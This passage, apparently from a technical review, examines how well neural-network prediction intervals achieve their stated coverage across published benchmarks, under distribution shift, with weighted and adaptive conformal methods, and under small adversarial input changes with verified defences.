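None of this requires much extra computation, because most of the computation goes into training the networks. Sun and Liang know the true function and the noise in the K-StoNet test. With the 100 trained networks, they could draw 1,000 new outcomes for each test point, or calculate each interval's coverage probability exactly, and check whether coverage was close to 94% at every point. They could do the same for the intervals averaged over 25 epochs to see which test points account for the extra 0.2 percentage points of coverage.

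## How large the gap is on ordinary test data

Three comparisons of interval methods have measured coverage on test cases from the same source as the training cases, and their results appear to conflict. On the same nine data sets, 95% intervals from ensembles of networks covered 63% of outcomes in one comparison and 98% in another. Most of this difference arises because the two kinds of ensemble interval included different parts of the error in their widths.

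### The three comparisons

Kompa and colleagues tested 95% intervals on nine public data sets, with 20 splits into training and test cases. They chose each network's settings by its prediction error on validation data. Besides ensembles and dropout, they tested stochastic variational inference, which learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, and a version that needs less computation because it does this only for the last layer. They also tested linear regression and Gaussian processes, which treat outcomes at similar inputs as correlated normal variables.

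Dewolf and colleagues tested 90% intervals on ten data sets of 135 to 52,397 cases, with 50 random splits. Their networks had one hidden layer of 64 units. They ran most methods twice, once with all the training data and once with half of it, using the other half for conformal calibration.

Contarino, Schubert Kabban and colleagues (2022) compared bootstrap and conformal intervals at the 95% level in *Constructing Prediction Intervals with Neural Networks*. They used the nine data sets from Kompa and colleagues, the release years of 515,345 songs, and 10,000 images of handwritten digits whose angle of rotation the network had to predict. For each data set, they tried many network designs, then tested every method with the best one in ten runs of 100 test cases each.

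The table gives each method's average coverage across the data sets and its lowest and highest coverage on any single data set. Widths from Kompa and colleagues and from Dewolf and colleagues are in standard deviations of the outcome. The Dewolf widths leave out two very skewed data sets. Widths from Contarino and colleagues are multiples of the narrowest method's width on each data set.

| Interval | Data | Nominal level | Average coverage | Lowest and highest | Width |
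| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread of 40 networks | Kompa and colleagues, 9 sets | 95% | 62.7% | 39.2%, 91.6% | 0.50 |
| Spread of dropout passes | same | 95% | 60.2% | 35.7%, 92.1% | 0.81 |
| Spread of last-layer dropout | same | 95% | 17.9% | 9.3%, 26.8% | 0.19 |
| Variational inference | same | 95% | 95.9% | 90.6%, 98.1% | 1.55 |
| Last-layer variational inference | same | 95% | 95.6% | 86.5%, 99.4% | 1.29 |
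| Gaussian process | same | 95% | 96.0% | 88.6%, 99.9% | 1.86 |
| Linear regression | same | 95% | 94.3% | 89.6%, 96.5% | 2.23 |
| Spread of dropout passes | Dewolf and colleagues, 10 sets | 90% | 61.7% | 30.9%, 96.2% | 0.56 |
| Dropout plus noise | same | 90% | 94.1% | 86.5%, 100% | 1.38 |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | same | 90% | 94.1% | 88.4%, 99.5% | 1.60 |
| Quantile network | same | 90% | 90.0% | 80.7%, 99.7% | 1.29 |
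| Gaussian process | same, 8 sets | 90% | 88.3% | 78.2%, 92.8% | 1.62 |
| Dropout plus noise, calibrated | same, 10 sets | 90% | 90.3% | 90.0%, 90.9% | 1.44 |
| Deep ensemble, calibrated | same | 90% | 90.1% | 89.3%, 90.9% | 1.66 |
| Quantile network, calibrated | same | 90% | 90.1% | 89.9%, 90.4% | 1.51 |
| Constant-width conformal | same | 90% | 90.1% | 89.9%, 90.6% | 1.54 |
| Bootstrap, 1,000 networks | Contarino and colleagues, 11 sets | 95% | 97.9% | 95.0%, 100% | 1.33 |
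| Cross-conformal, 20 networks | same | 95% | 96.6% | 94.2%, 99.6% | 1.13 |
| Full conformal, 10,001 networks | same | 95% | 94.9% | 93.9%, 96.3% | 1.16 |
| Split conformal, 1 network | same | 95% | 94.5% | 91.9%, 96.1% | 1.39 |

### Intervals that leave out the noise

Every method in the table whose average coverage was far below its nominal level built its intervals only from the spread of predictions, which leaves out the noise in the data. Kompa and colleagues built their dropout intervals the same way as their ensemble intervals, from the percentiles of 200 passes.

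On data about the output of a power plant, the Gaussian process intervals were 0.98 standard deviations wide and covered 96.1% of outcomes. If the errors are normal, their standard deviation must be about 0.236 on the same scale. Intervals as narrow as the ensemble's, 0.249, should then cover about 40.3% of outcomes, and Kompa and colleagues measured 40.1%. The ensemble's intervals were therefore centered about as well as the Gaussian process's, and their narrowness explains the whole shortfall in coverage. The variance among the predictions of the ensemble's networks was only about 7% of the variance of the errors.

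The differences between data sets fit the same explanation. Ensemble coverage was highest for yacht resistance (91.6%), building energy use (86.7%) and naval engines (80.4%), whose outcomes come from physical tests or computer simulations with little noise. It was about 40% for wine quality, protein structure and the power plant.

Dewolf and colleagues ran the most direct test, comparing dropout networks with and without a noise estimate. Both versions used the same network design and averaged 50 passes. The 90% intervals covered 61.7% of outcomes on average without the noise estimate and 94.1% with it. On the power plant data, dropout without the estimate covered 35.2% of outcomes, while a deep ensemble of five networks, which includes a noise estimate, covered 94.0%.

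Kompa and colleagues concluded that ensembles and dropout produce overconfident intervals. This still holds for intervals based only on the spread of the predictions, but it is out of date for ensembles and dropout networks that estimate the noise. Their comparison does not show that variational inference is better than ensembles, because its intervals were evidently wide enough to include the noise and the ensemble's were not. Variational inference also fell short on the wine data, where it covered 90.6% of outcomes and its last-layer version covered 86.5%.

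### Model variance counted twice

The bootstrap intervals of Contarino and colleagues, who describe the method as conservative, covered outcomes more often than claimed. At the 95% level, they covered 97.9% of outcomes on average and every outcome in the naval data.

The variance used for the interval is the variance of the bootstrap networks' predictions plus the mean squared error of each network on the cases left out of its sample. That error already includes the model variance. Heskes subtracted it, but Contarino and colleagues did not, so they count it twice.

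If the noise variance is 1 and the model variance of a single bootstrap network is 0.2, the squared left-out errors average 1.2, and adding the spread between networks gives 1.4. This counts the model variance twice. The interval is centered on the average of all the networks, whose error on a new case has a variance between 1.0 and 1.2, so a 95% interval would cover between 96.6% and 98.0%. With no noise, coverage would be at least 99.4%, which fits the result on the naval data. A second version of the bootstrap adds a randomly chosen left-out error to each network's prediction and takes percentiles. It also counts the model variance twice, and it covered 97.8%.

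Intervals that cover more often than they claim are wider than they need to be. On Boston house prices, the bootstrap intervals covered 98.4% of test values and were 27% wider than the cross-conformal intervals, which covered 95.0%.

Like CV+, cross-conformal prediction trains several networks, each without one part of the data. For each candidate outcome, it finds the share of each network's errors on its left-out data that are larger than the network's error would be if the candidate were the true outcome. It averages these shares over the networks and keeps the candidate if the average is at least 5%. The resulting intervals also cover slightly too often, at 96.6% with 20 networks. When the networks disagree, the average is less likely to fall below 5% than the share from any one network, so the method rejects fewer candidates. Coverage was highest on the naval data, at 99.6%.

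### Outcomes that are far from normal

The 90% intervals from the deep ensembles and the dropout networks with noise covered about 94% of outcomes. Heavy-tailed errors could explain much of this excess. If the errors follow a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a 90% interval based on the normal distribution covers 93.5% of outcomes even when the standard deviation is right. The excess would be smaller at the 95% level, where coverage would be 95.7%.

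In two of the data sets, on comments on Facebook pages and blog posts, most outcomes are small and a few are enormous. Deep ensembles and dropout networks with noise covered about 96% of these outcomes, but their intervals were roughly a hundred times as wide as those of other methods. Calibration brought coverage to 90% but left the intervals unreasonably wide. Dewolf and colleagues found that the widths fell sharply when they discarded the largest outcomes. They also suggest that a huge interval may be reasonable for an outlier the network has almost no information about. Calibrated quantile networks, which make no assumption about the shape of the errors, had intervals only 0.29 and 0.27 standard deviations wide on the two data sets.

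Quantile networks averaged 90.0% coverage before calibration, but this is not good evidence that the pinball loss gives the right coverage. Dewolf and colleagues trained the networks to predict the 10th and 90th percentiles, which would normally give an 80% interval, and decided when to stop training by looking at the coverage and width of the intervals on validation cases. Coverage also varied widely between data sets, from 80.7% on a traffic data set with 135 cases to 99.7% on the naval data.

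### Network design and errors from the wrong cases

Contarino and colleagues tested 54 designs on each of the ten tabular data sets, with one to three hidden layers, 5 to 100 units per layer and three activation functions. None of these choices significantly affected the coverage of split conformal intervals. Most of them affected the coverage of bootstrap intervals, which was usually higher for larger, better-fitting networks. Bai and colleagues found the opposite for quantile networks, where coverage was lower for larger networks. Quantile networks learn their intervals from the training outcomes, which a large network can fit too closely, while the bootstrap estimates noise from cases that each network was not trained on.

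Network design greatly affected interval width for both methods. Bigger networks gave narrower intervals, but going beyond two layers of 50 units usually helped little. The network with the smallest prediction error did not give the narrowest valid intervals on any of the 11 data sets. Choosing a network by its prediction error, as Kompa and colleagues did, may therefore not give the best intervals.

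When Dewolf and colleagues calibrated on the training cases themselves, coverage fell sharply for some models, similar to the drop for the body-weight network. Even with separate calibration cases, a few results fell below the guaranteed average coverage. At the 90% level, calibrated Gaussian processes covered only 85.9% of the naval data, averaged over 50 splits. The standard error of that average is about 0.3 points, so the shortfall is too large to be due to chance, and the calculation probably departed from the standard procedure.

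Contarino and colleagues also tried a conformal score based on the estimated density of the errors, which can give asymmetric intervals. It made the intervals 5.8% narrower on average, but coverage fell from 93.9% to 87.6% on the song data with split conformal prediction, and from 95.8% to 89.0% on the concrete data with 20-fold cross-conformal prediction. Coverage may have fallen because they estimated the density from the same errors they used for calibration, which invalidates the coverage guarantee.

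### What calibration costs

Holding cases back for calibration does more harm when training on them would have improved the network more. Dewolf and colleagues' 8,192 cases from a simulated robot arm are an extreme example. The deep ensemble explained 93% of the variance in the outcome when trained on all the training data. When trained on half of it, the ensemble explained 70%, and its calibrated intervals were 58% wider. The quantile network already covered 90.8% of these outcomes, so its coverage needed almost no correction, but calibration still made its intervals 26% wider.

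Calibration can also narrow intervals that are too wide. On the Facebook data, it made the quantile network's intervals 28% narrower and lowered coverage from 91.6% to 90.2%. On the power plant data, it made the deep ensemble's intervals 11% narrower and lowered coverage from 94.0% to 90.0%.

When Dewolf and colleagues used 75% of the data for training and 25% for calibration, instead of splitting it evenly, the intervals were 7% narrower on average and coverage hardly changed. Cross-conformal prediction uses every case for both training and calibration. On the yacht data, which have only 308 cases, cross-conformal intervals from 20 networks were 37% narrower than split conformal intervals and covered 96.0% of outcomes, compared with 95.0%.

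Full conformal prediction does not split the training data. For each new case, it tries many candidate outcomes, retrains the network with each one added to the training data, and forms the interval from the candidates whose errors are not unusually large. With 100 candidates for each of 100 test cases, one run required training 10,001 networks. Its intervals were slightly wider on average than those from 20-fold cross-conformal prediction, but its coverage was closer to 95%.

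Calibrated intervals for the STAR data on pupils' test scores were barely informative. They were only 4% to 7% narrower than the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of all scores, which contains 90% of the scores without using any information about the pupil. That range is 3.24 standard deviations wide. For the power plant data, the calibrated intervals were about a fifth as wide as the corresponding range.

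### How much of the variation is chance

Most of the variation from split to split in the calibrated results is due to chance. The concrete data have 1,030 cases, and each split by Dewolf and colleagues used 412 for calibration and 206 for testing. With samples of this size, chance alone would give the measured coverage at the 90% level a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. The calibrated methods' actual standard deviations were 2.2 to 2.8 points. For the traffic data, with 54 calibration cases and 27 test cases, the standard deviation expected from chance is 7.1 points, and the actual figures were 5.6 to 8.2.

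The large shortfalls in the table are far too big to be due to chance. Contarino and colleagues' average for each data set comes from 1,000 test results and has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so most of the differences between split and full conformal prediction are too small to interpret. The bootstrap's excess is much larger than the standard error on most data sets.

### Bias in parts of the data

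Contarino and colleagues also measured coverage within parts of two data sets. In the Boston data, neighborhoods that border the Charles River have higher house prices. At the 95% level, split conformal intervals covered only 79.0% of these prices and 20-fold cross-conformal intervals covered 86.4%, compared with 95.1% for the bootstrap. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from 81 test results, some of them repeats.

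The other example is predicting the energy needed to heat a building. Where the network predicted a heating load between 20 and 30, split conformal intervals covered 80.6% of outcomes, and in most of the misses the prediction was too high. This suggests bias in that range, which a constant width cannot correct. Cross-conformal intervals covered 94.0% of these cases and bootstrap intervals 99.1%. The bootstrap's unnecessary width helped here because it left room for errors that the method had not measured. But widening every interval to protect a few groups makes many intervals wider than they need to be. Calibrating each group separately would put the extra width where it is needed.

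### Generative forecasts of brain activity

Some newer models generate many possible futures instead of a single prediction and use percentiles of those futures as the ends of an interval. In *FAST-Brain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a model for brain scans. It forecasts activity in up to 360 brain regions, 24 time steps at a time, from recent activity and the anatomical connections between regions. They trained it on the first 80% of each recording and tested it on the rest.

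Liu and colleagues checked the intervals with a calibration score. For each measurement, they sorted the generated future values by size, split them into equal groups, and counted how often the true value fell in each group. The score is the average absolute difference between these shares and the shares expected from a perfectly calibrated model, which would score 0. The published scores are consistent with ten groups, each with an expected share of 10%. With ten groups, a model that always generates the same future would score 0.160, because every true value would fall in the lowest or highest group. One of the older models in the comparison scored 0.160 on all three data sets.

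| Data | FAST-Brain | Best competing model | Worst competing model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated network, 20 regions | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.160 |
| Simulated brain signals with delays, 66 regions | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.160 |
| Real brain scans, 360 regions | 0.027 | 0.008 | 0.160 |

With ten groups, the coverage of an interval made up of whole groups can differ from the nominal level by at most five times the score. The 80% interval between the 10th and 90th percentiles could therefore be off by at most 2.5 points on the simpler simulation and 13.5 points on the real scans. The score does not show whether the interval covers too often or too rarely.

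The best-calibrated model on the real scans was an older diffusion model called SSSD, whose 80% interval had coverage at most 4 points from 80%. But the correlations between brain regions in its generated signals hardly resembled the real ones, with an agreement score of 0.19 against 0.94 for FAST-Brain, where 1 is perfect. A model can have nearly the right coverage for each measurement and still get the relationships between measurements wrong.

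## Coverage when new data differ from the training data

The comparisons so far tested intervals on cases from the same source as the training cases. In practice a network meets other cases, such as next year's patients or those of another hospital. Kompa and colleagues also tested changed data, but only for classification. Three kinds of change matter for regression intervals:

- A change in the inputs, or covariate shift, makes some kinds of case more common and others rarer, while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. A body-weight network might start to see more elderly patients.
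- A change in the relation alters the outcomes that go with a given input. If a new scanner produces darker images, the same image now belongs to a patient of a different weight.
- In deliberate manipulation, somebody makes a small change to the input that has a large effect on the network's output but none on the true outcome.

A change in the inputs can lower coverage even if the network predicts the mean perfectly. In the earlier example of two equal groups of patients, one with twice the noise of the other, coverage of the ±9.87 kg interval falls from 95% to 91.0% if the noisier group grows to 90% of patients.

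Coverage falls much further when the predictions themselves go wrong. If a prediction is off by one noise standard deviation, a ±1.96σ interval covers

Φ(1.96 − 1) − Φ(−1.96 − 1) = 83.0%

instead of 95%. Coverage is 48.4% if the prediction is off by two standard deviations and 14.9% if it is off by three.

Each way of building intervals relies on an assumption that these changes can break.

| Approach | Inputs change | Relation changes | Somebody alters the input |
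| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance formula, with or without epoch averaging | Noise may be larger at the new inputs, and the network may fit badly there | The network and its noise estimate describe the old relation | The formula measures sensitivity to the weights, not to the input |
| Ensembles and resampled networks | The spread grows only if the networks extrapolate differently | All the networks learned the old relation and can agree on a wrong answer | One alteration may mislead all the networks |
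| Networks that output the ends | Few or no training cases determined the ends there | The ends are percentiles of the old outcomes | The ends move with the altered input |
| Held-out calibration | Calibration errors no longer represent new errors, but weights can correct this | Calibration errors no longer represent new errors, and weights based on inputs cannot correct this | Calibration errors come from unaltered inputs |

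Sun and Liang drew the new cases in their K-StoNet test from the same distribution as the training cases, so the test does not show how epoch averaging performs when the distribution changes. Averaging probably helps little in that case, because predictions from different epochs of one run share most of their error.

### Calibrated intervals on changed images

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, tested 90% intervals on 12 data sets of small images, with 6,592 to 20,614 training images each, using the same standard image architecture for every network. After training, they corrected each method's intervals on held-out validation images, with the same correction as conformalized quantile regression (CQR), so that exactly 90% of the validation outcomes fell inside. The validation images came from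 the same source as the training images, but in most of the data sets the test images did not.

Gustafsson and colleagues used two data sets with no shift, one on counting cells and one on estimating the angle of a chair, and made two shifted versions of each. In the "tails" versions the training outcomes came from the middle of the range, and in the "gap" versions from its two ends, while the test outcomes covered the whole range. The other six data sets are real. In one, the network learned to estimate heart volumes from contracted hearts and was tested on relaxed, larger ones. In another, it learned to estimate the area of buildings in two American cities and was tested on rural Austria.

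The table gives the coverage of five methods, averaged over five repetitions. The "spread only" ensemble does not estimate noise, so its correction on the validation images has to account for it.

| Data set | Constant-width conformal | Ensemble, spread only | Network with mean and variance | Ensemble with mean and variance | Quantile network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cell counts, no shift | 91.2% | 89.9% | 90.3% | 90.1% | 90.5% |
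| Cell counts, tails | 55.4% | 50.1% | 54.4% | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| Cell counts, gap | 64.0% | 67.7% | 66.0% | 70.7% | 64.5% |
| Chair angle, no shift | 90.5% | 91.0% | 90.2% | 91.0% | 90.6% |
| Chair angle, tails | 61.6% | 61.2% | 62.3% | 61.7% | 66.1% |
| Chair angle, gap | 66.0% | 75.0% | 69.4% | 73.1% | 69.6% |
| Wealth, other African countries | 87.1% | 87.3% | 84.5% | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Heart volume, larger hearts | 60.3% | 70.7% | 73.1% | 79.6% | 71.1% |
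| Brain tumor area, other patients | 88.6% | 87.8% | 87.4% | 86.8% | 87.9% |
| Skin lesion area, Austria to Australia | 70.8% | 74.2% | 79.7% | 82.3% | 72.0% |
| Cell nuclei area, other hospitals | 84.1% | 81.3% | 58.9% | 54.9% | 68.4% |
| Building area, US to Austria | 63.8% | 77.2% | 69.9% | 81.2% | 76.3% |

Without a shift, all five methods had coverage within about one percentage point of 90%. With a shift, every method fell short of 90% on every data set. The shortfalls were smallest for brain tumors, where Gustafsson and colleagues split the patients at random. The brain tumor data come from only 484 scans, and slices of one scan resemble each other, so chance could explain a shortfall of two or three points.

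Average coverage on the tails data includes familiar images, so it overstates coverage on unfamiliar ones. About half of the test images of cells had counts outside the training range of 50 to 150. If coverage was still 90% inside that range, it was 10% to 27% outside it. The same calculation for the chairs gives 4% to 18%. Coverage in the gaps was better, about 38% to 51% for cells and 18% to 45% for chairs, presumably because the networks had training images on both sides of each gap.

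No method had the best coverage on all ten shifted data sets. The ensemble that predicts a mean and variance was best on five but worst on the cell nuclei, where the constant-width intervals did best. Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain this reversal. Coverage generally fell further where prediction error rose more between validation and test images, but the cell nuclei were again the exception.

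Some methods could also withhold an interval. One version modeled the density of the network's internal features on the training images, and gave no interval when an image's density was lower than that of about 95% of validation images. On the six synthetic data sets, this brought coverage to between 89% and 91%, but in the worst cases only about half of the images received an interval. On heart volumes, 29% of the images received no interval, yet coverage rose only from 73% to 75%. Predictions can therefore be wrong even for images whose features resemble those of the training images.

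### A wider range of methods on engineering data

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, compared 12 methods at the 95% level on seven data sets, with three degrees of shift. The first is an ordinary random split. In the mild shift, cases with a high value of one variable, such as temperature, are rarer in the training data and more common in the test data, but both cover the full range. In the severe shift, the test cases lie outside the range of the training data. For example, the training data for a power plant come from the coolest 75% of hours and the test data from the hottest 25%. In two data sets, the severe shift is instead a change in the relation between inputs and output. In one, the jet engines in the test data develop a fault that the training engines never had, and in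 the other, an air-quality sensor goes through its first winter.

The table shows eight of the methods and gives interval widths as shares of the full range of outcomes. The conformal methods use decision trees or Gaussian processes, so the benchmark does not include a calibrated neural network.

| Method | Coverage, no shift | Mild shift | Severe shift | Width, severe shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
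| Deep ensemble of 5 | 96% | 91% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Dropout plus noise | 96% | 93% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Variational inference | 96% | 90% | 54% | 0.29 |
| Quantile network | 90% | 85% | 46% | 0.27 |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Constant-width conformal, trees | 96% | 89% | 48% | 0.22 |
| CQR, trees | 96% | 91% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 0.67 |

Under the mild shift, coverage again fell further in some groups than on average. The deep ensemble covered 91% of outcomes overall but 81% in its worst group. On three data sets, the groups were defined by ranges of the shifted variable.

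Under severe shifts, coverage fell most where the model had to extrapolate. Across the 11 methods that always give an interval, coverage averaged 46% on the five data sets that required extrapolation and 81% on the two where the relation between inputs and output changed. These averages do not show that a changed relation is harmless, because the typical prediction error grew only 1.4-fold on the engines and twofold on the air sensor, compared with 70-fold on yachts faster than any in the training data. Across methods and data sets, coverage tended to fall more where the prediction error grew more (rank correlation 0.74).

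Decision trees predict a constant beyond their training range, so intervals built on them stay the same even as the outcome changes. For buildings with more glazing than any in the training data, tree-based intervals covered at most 4% of outcomes, with or without calibration. Gaussian processes revert to a wide default interval far from the training data. On ship engine data, a Gaussian process covered every outcome, but its intervals were twice as wide as the whole range of outcomes.

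Tuning on the old data did not help with severe shifts either. Settings that improved the intervals on validation data also tended to improve them on test data when the shift was mild or absent, but the correlation was close to zero (0.04) when the shift was severe.

Calibration can fail less noticeably when the cases come in clusters. The jet-engine data contain many measurements of each engine. When Lawal and colleagues drew calibration measurements from engines that were also in the training data, constant-width intervals covered 90% of outcomes on new engines, compared with 96% when no engine was in both sets. Coverage can fall much further when the data come from a new source. In *SteelAgent* (2026), calibrated 90% intervals for the strength of steel covered under 38% of outcomes, 52.4 points short, when the test data came from a source left out of training. These intervals also used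 decision trees.

### Does the spread of an ensemble grow on unfamiliar data?

An ensemble's intervals would widen automatically after a shift if its networks disagreed more wherever they were wrong, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026), three independently trained generative networks agreed on requests similar to their training data and disagreed on others, although the experiment did not involve prediction intervals. In the engineering benchmark, the median rank correlation between the width of the deep ensemble's intervals and the size of its errors was 0.65 after a severe shift. On seven of Gustafsson and colleagues' ten shifted data sets, an ensemble of networks that predict a mean and variance covered more outcomes than a single network of the same kind.

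But the growth was too small, and the deep ensemble that ranked its errors well covered only 60% of outcomes in the engineering data. *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification* (De Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues, 2023) also describes deep ensembles as often overconfident outside the training domain. It proposes encouraging large weights while still fitting the training data, so that the networks differ more there.

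Gustafsson and colleagues also tested rejecting images whose spread exceeded the 95th percentile on validation images. On the tails version of the cell counts, where about half of the test images lay outside the training range, this rule rejected only 25% of the test images for the ensemble, and coverage on the rest rose from 59% to 66%. The density method rejected 46%. On heart volumes, rejecting images with a large spread lowered coverage from 80% to 76%.

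The record is mixed because ordinary training does not determine how networks behave far from the data. Networks built from the most common kind of hidden unit extrapolate along straight lines, which may diverge or converge. Lawal and colleagues suggest that rescaling might repair intervals whose widths already increase with the errors. But the right scale would have to come from outcomes in the new conditions, and they did not test whether a scale fitted to the old data would work.

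### Weighting the calibration cases

If only the inputs change, a calibration set can be made to resemble the new population. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration case by the ratio of new to old input densities,

w(x) = (density of x among new inputs) / (density of x among old inputs)

For a new case x, calibration case i gets the share

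pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

The new case's share is w(x) divided by the same total, and its unknown error counts as infinite. The half-width q is the smallest value for which the calibration cases with errors no larger than q have a combined share of at least 1 − α. With equal weights, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

In the two-group example, patients from the quieter group get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and those from the noisier group get 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. With a large calibration set, the half-width rises from 9.87 to 11.49 kg and average coverage returns to 95%.

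The guarantee of average coverage has three conditions:

1. The relation between input and outcome must not change.
2. Every kind of new input must also occur in the old population, since otherwise the ratio is infinite.
3. The ratio must be known, at least up to a constant factor.

An analyst usually estimates the ratio, for example by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. This requires many new inputs but no new outcomes. *KMM-CP* (2026) uses kernel mean matching, which chooses weights that make the old inputs resemble the new ones. A related method in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* handles label shift, in which the frequency of the outcomes changes but the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same.

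Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using a linear regression and a nominal level of 90%. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2% of outcomes without a shift and 82.2% after an artificial change in the inputs. Weighting with the true ratio restored coverage to 90.8%, but coverage varied more from trial to trial. Unequal weights make the calibration set act like a smaller one, with an effective size of about

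(Σ w(xᵢ))² / Σ w(xᵢ)²

In the two-group example, 1,000 calibration patients have an effective sample size of about 610. The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that a user who calibrates once can get a high-probability guarantee by running the weighted method at a stricter level.

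A new case that is rare in the calibration data gets a large share of the total weight. At the 95% level, the interval becomes infinite once w(x) exceeds one nineteenth of the calibration cases' total weight. Lawal and colleagues, who count an infinite interval as declining to answer, found that under their mild shift weighted CQR covered 95% of the outcomes for which it gave a finite interval. On the six data sets with known weights, it covered 92% in the worst group, compared with 83% for ordinary CQR. But it gave infinite intervals for 76% of the yacht cases, where the effective calibration size was 7, and 54% of the building cases, where it was 12. Using the true weights did not reduce the number of infinite intervals, so they were caused by the small samples, not by errors in the estimated ratio.

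Under the severe shift, weighted CQR declined to answer in 98% of cases on the five data sets that required extrapolation, which is the right response when the training data contain nothing similar. On concrete strength, only 67% of the intervals it did give covered the outcome, though there were only about eight per run. Where the relation between inputs and outcome had changed, its intervals covered 97% of the engine outcomes and 95% of the air-quality outcomes it answered. No theory guarantees this coverage, because a change in the relation cannot be detected from the inputs alone.

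### Adjusting the level after each outcome

When outcomes arrive soon after the predictions, an analyst can correct the intervals without knowing what kind of change has occurred. The method of Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replaces the fixed α with a value that changes over time:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

where err(t) is 1 if the interval at time t missed and 0 if it contained the outcome, and γ is a step size. The next interval uses the conformal quantile at level 1 − α(t+1). With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers α(t) by 0.00475, which widens the next interval, and each hit raises it by 0.00025. One miss thus offsets 19 hits.

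The long-run miss rate approaches α for any sequence of data whatsoever. If α(t) falls below zero, the interval becomes infinite and cannot miss, so α(t) rises again. If it exceeds 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so α(t) falls. Since α(t) stays between −γ and 1 + γ, the hits and misses have to balance, and after T steps the miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (Tγ)

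With the values above and a starting value of α(1) = 0.05, this bound is 19 percentage points after 1,000 outcomes and takes 19,100 outcomes to fall to one point. It is a worst case, and actual convergence is usually much faster.

The result guarantees the right coverage only on average over time, not at each moment. Infinite intervals with an empty one every twentieth time would also satisfy it. The intervals also take time to adjust. If predictions suddenly become wrong by one noise standard deviation while the calibration errors stay the same, the miss rate jumps from 5% to 17%. On the average path, it is still about 10% after 70 outcomes and 7.6% after 110. A larger γ speeds up the adjustment but makes the interval width fluctuate more.

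Gibbs and Candès tested 90% intervals for daily stock market volatility, using a standard financial model instead of a network. With a fixed level, coverage for Fannie Mae, a mortgage company at the center of the 2008 financial crisis, fell far below 90% over a moving window of 500 days. Adjusting the level kept coverage within the range expected if each interval independently had a 10% chance of missing. They showed four of 12 stocks, chosen because the fixed level clearly failed on them, but the adjustment worked well on all 12.

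*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022) presents a later version that also tunes γ over time. It limits how much its loss can exceed that of a good choice made in hindsight, over every time window of a chosen length. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes most existing methods as slow to adapt and proposes a faster one. None of these methods can help when the outcome becomes known only years later, or never.

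### Deliberately altered inputs

Small changes to the inputs, chosen to harm predictions, can lower coverage without widening the intervals. In *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained quantile networks to predict the total reward of software agents in three simulated games, and calibrated 90% intervals on 2,000 cases. They moved each input number by up to 0.04 in the direction that most harmed the prediction. Coverage fell to 74.5%, 76.8% and 84.1% in the three games, while the intervals kept almost the same width. Their defense uses verification software to compute how far a network's outputs can move when the input changes by up to a chosen amount. Extending each interval to those limits, or calibrating on the worst-case errors, guarantees average coverage against any change up to that size. With the defense set for changes of up to 0.04,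 coverage was 92.4% to 99.1%, and the intervals were 22% to 74% wider than the undefended ones.

The guarantee holds only if the user chooses a large enough limit and the other conditions of conformal prediction hold. The method is also limited to small and medium-sized networks, because the software's bounds become too loose or too slow to compute for large ones. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) leaves the intervals unchanged and calculates how far their coverage could fall under an attack of any size. It uses networks whose output cannot change faster than a fixed rate as the input changes. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, guarantee that a prediction averaged over random changes to the input stays stable under an attack. This protects the center of an interval but does not by itself guarantee coverage.
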